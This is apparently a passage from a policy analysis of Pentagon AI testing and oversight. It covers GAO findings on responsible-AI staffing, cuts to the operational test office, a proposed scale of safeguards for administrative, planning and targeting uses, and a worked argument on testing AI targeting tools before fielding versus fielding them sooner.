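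The Pentagon's central Responsible AI Division was allowed ten posts and had filled three by February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. By April, the department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for carrying out its responsible AI tenets. A council meant to help different parts of the military share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four of the ten components reported problems in that period that collaboration could have eased.

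GAO recommended that the Pentagon write a charter for the council and address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October.

### Guidance on generative AI

In *Responsible AI*, the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) offers one toolkit for AI in general and another for generative AI. It says that it does not develop or deploy AI that conflicts with the ethical principles. The office presents the toolkits as resources for developers, not as a requirement that a model pass a particular test before an officer may use it to rank targets.

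Officials said the council had stopped meeting partly because of work on a generative AI toolkit. Lack of access is a more serious problem. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog's summary of the GAO study, reports that the Marine Corps could not get Responsible AI tools in its classified environment, where armed forces keep target lists. The Air Force complained that suppliers revealed too little about their models' data and algorithms. Testers can measure errors without that information, but they will find it harder to guess where a model is likely to fail.

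Hegseth's January strategy also changed what "Responsible AI" means. Under the strategy, the department should use models without supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military uses. This change concerns which uses are allowed and adds no test of how well a model works.

### Cuts to the independent test office

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs an office that checks whether new weapons work before troops depend on them. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office, saying it did redundant work the law did not require. He expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. The individual armed services still have their own test teams.

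Published figures for the cuts to the Pentagon's testing office differ because some count authorised posts and others count people. The order cut authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). But the office had only 94 people at the time, and the plan was to keep 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). The plan therefore cut the number of people by about half. The 2026 article describes 45 positions in September 2025 as a partial recovery, but that is one fewer than the 46 in the original plan.

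The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some programmes left the list because their testing had finished or the Pentagon had cancelled them, so staff cuts do not explain the whole drop. The remaining staff told GAO that they each had more programmes, often in subjects outside their expertise. GAO concluded that weapons with undocumented faults were more likely to reach troops, though it did not identify a case of this happening.

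The office also oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a faster purchasing route. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) asks Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of such programmes and of classified ones. It also notes the office's shortage of secure workspace. Both points matter for targeting software, because testers need secure workspace to examine a system on a secret network.

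The office may face more cuts. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to Liang, although the Senate committee's draft would give it new work testing AI. Congress had already required the defence secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. Senator Warren, one of the main critics of the cuts, argues in a letter that the Pentagon is not meeting this requirement (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

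In 2026 the office removed its annual reports, including old ones, from public view. An official said enemies could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The concern is plausible, since language models are good at combining scattered facts. But it is a stronger argument for removing certain details than for hiding whether a weapon passed its tests.

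Testing also depends on learning what happened after a strike. In May 2026 the inspector general found that the Pentagon's civilian-harm programme had lost staff and data funding, which could make this harder. Without reliable records of which strikes killed civilians, engineers cannot compare a system's error rate in war with its rate in tests, or tell when old test results no longer apply.

### Different tests for different uses

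Legislators, researchers and the Red Cross have proposed most of the safeguards in the table below, and the Pentagon already requires some of them for weapons. The table adapts them to the three kinds of use. No government is known to have adopted this scale.

| Safeguard | Administrative use | Planning use | Targeting use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks before fielding | Staff compare sample outputs with the documents | Planners look for omissions and plant contradictory reports | Testers examine the model, the officers and the whole process against a team playing the enemy |
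| Operator certification | A short course | Practice in finding missing facts | A certificate for each function, with regular tests in identifying targets by hand |
| Logging | Normal document history | The request, sources, model version and answer | The same, plus what the officer saw, changed and approved |
| Monitoring | Complaints and spot checks | Comparison of forecasts with events | Spot checks against original sources and a review after each strike |
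| Retesting | After a major change | After a change of model or region | Before use, after any change to the model, its data or enemy tactics |
| Withdrawal | Staff stop using a faulty function | Staff return to the old method | A named officer can suspend the function at once, and staff have practised without it |

Directive 3000.09 calls for certified training, Senator Kelly's bill calls for the tests by hand, and the Senate committee's draft calls for the targeting logs. The 2021 tenets include real-time monitoring, and the Red Cross recommends suspending faulty software.

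Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose placing teams of data and evaluation specialists at the major American headquarters. These teams could do much of the retesting, because they would see the local data and notice when it changed. But they would work for the commanders who want the software, so an independent office should still check some of their results.

A tool should be tested more rigorously when its output is put to a more consequential use, such as when a squadron clerk's table starts being used to schedule strikes. If an analyst starts asking a summarising tool which building matters most, the tool needs the tests required for targeting.

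### The case for fielding sooner

Slow testing can also lead to deaths. If software would find enemy missile launchers before they fire, every month of delay leaves soldiers and civilians exposed to those missiles. Military Times reported that Hegseth said in November 2025 that the Pentagon meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", which means accepting more problems with new equipment so that troops face less danger in battle. WSKG reported that in a speech the following January, he called committee cycles of months and years unacceptable.

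The strength of this argument depends heavily on how quickly a force would notice a bad system. Suppose a new tool has a 90% chance of saving two lives a week and a 10% chance of causing ten deaths a week. An eight-week test that always identifies the bad version would also delay the good one, which would lose an average of 0.9 × 2 × 8 = 14.4 lives. If the force would otherwise take 26 weeks to notice the bad version, the test is worth the delay because it prevents an average of 0.1 × 10 × 26 = 26 deaths. If the force would notice in four weeks, the test prevents an average of only four deaths, so it is better to field the tool at once.

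The case for fielding targeting software early is much stronger for a gun crew that fires at vehicles in an open field than for a headquarters that bombs buildings behind enemy lines. The crew may learn from a drone overhead within minutes that the software chose badly, while the headquarters may never find out.

Forces also learn things from using a system that they cannot learn from trials. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want forces to put decision support systems in command centres during real operations, so that users develop good habits and engineers get feedback. They cite Maven as an example. The XVIII Airborne Corps' first experiment with it, in August 2020, did not go especially well, and a rigid pass mark might have ended the project then, but by 2022 the system was central to the corps' targeting.

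However, the corps made much of that progress in exercises, where soldiers and engineers could make mistakes and fix them without killing anyone. Maven's history supports early, repeated trials with real users at least as well as it supports early use in war.

A headquarters can also test a model during a war without relying on its untested ranking of targets. It could run the model on live data, withhold the results from the officers who choose targets, and later compare the model's list with theirs. Engineers would see how the model handled real gaps in the data and real deception, but not how officers react to its advice. To study those reactions, the headquarters could start with the ammunition forecasts that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose, provided that artillery units keep a reserve and staff can still order by hand. If the software underestimates what a battery needs, the battery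 will report the shortage.
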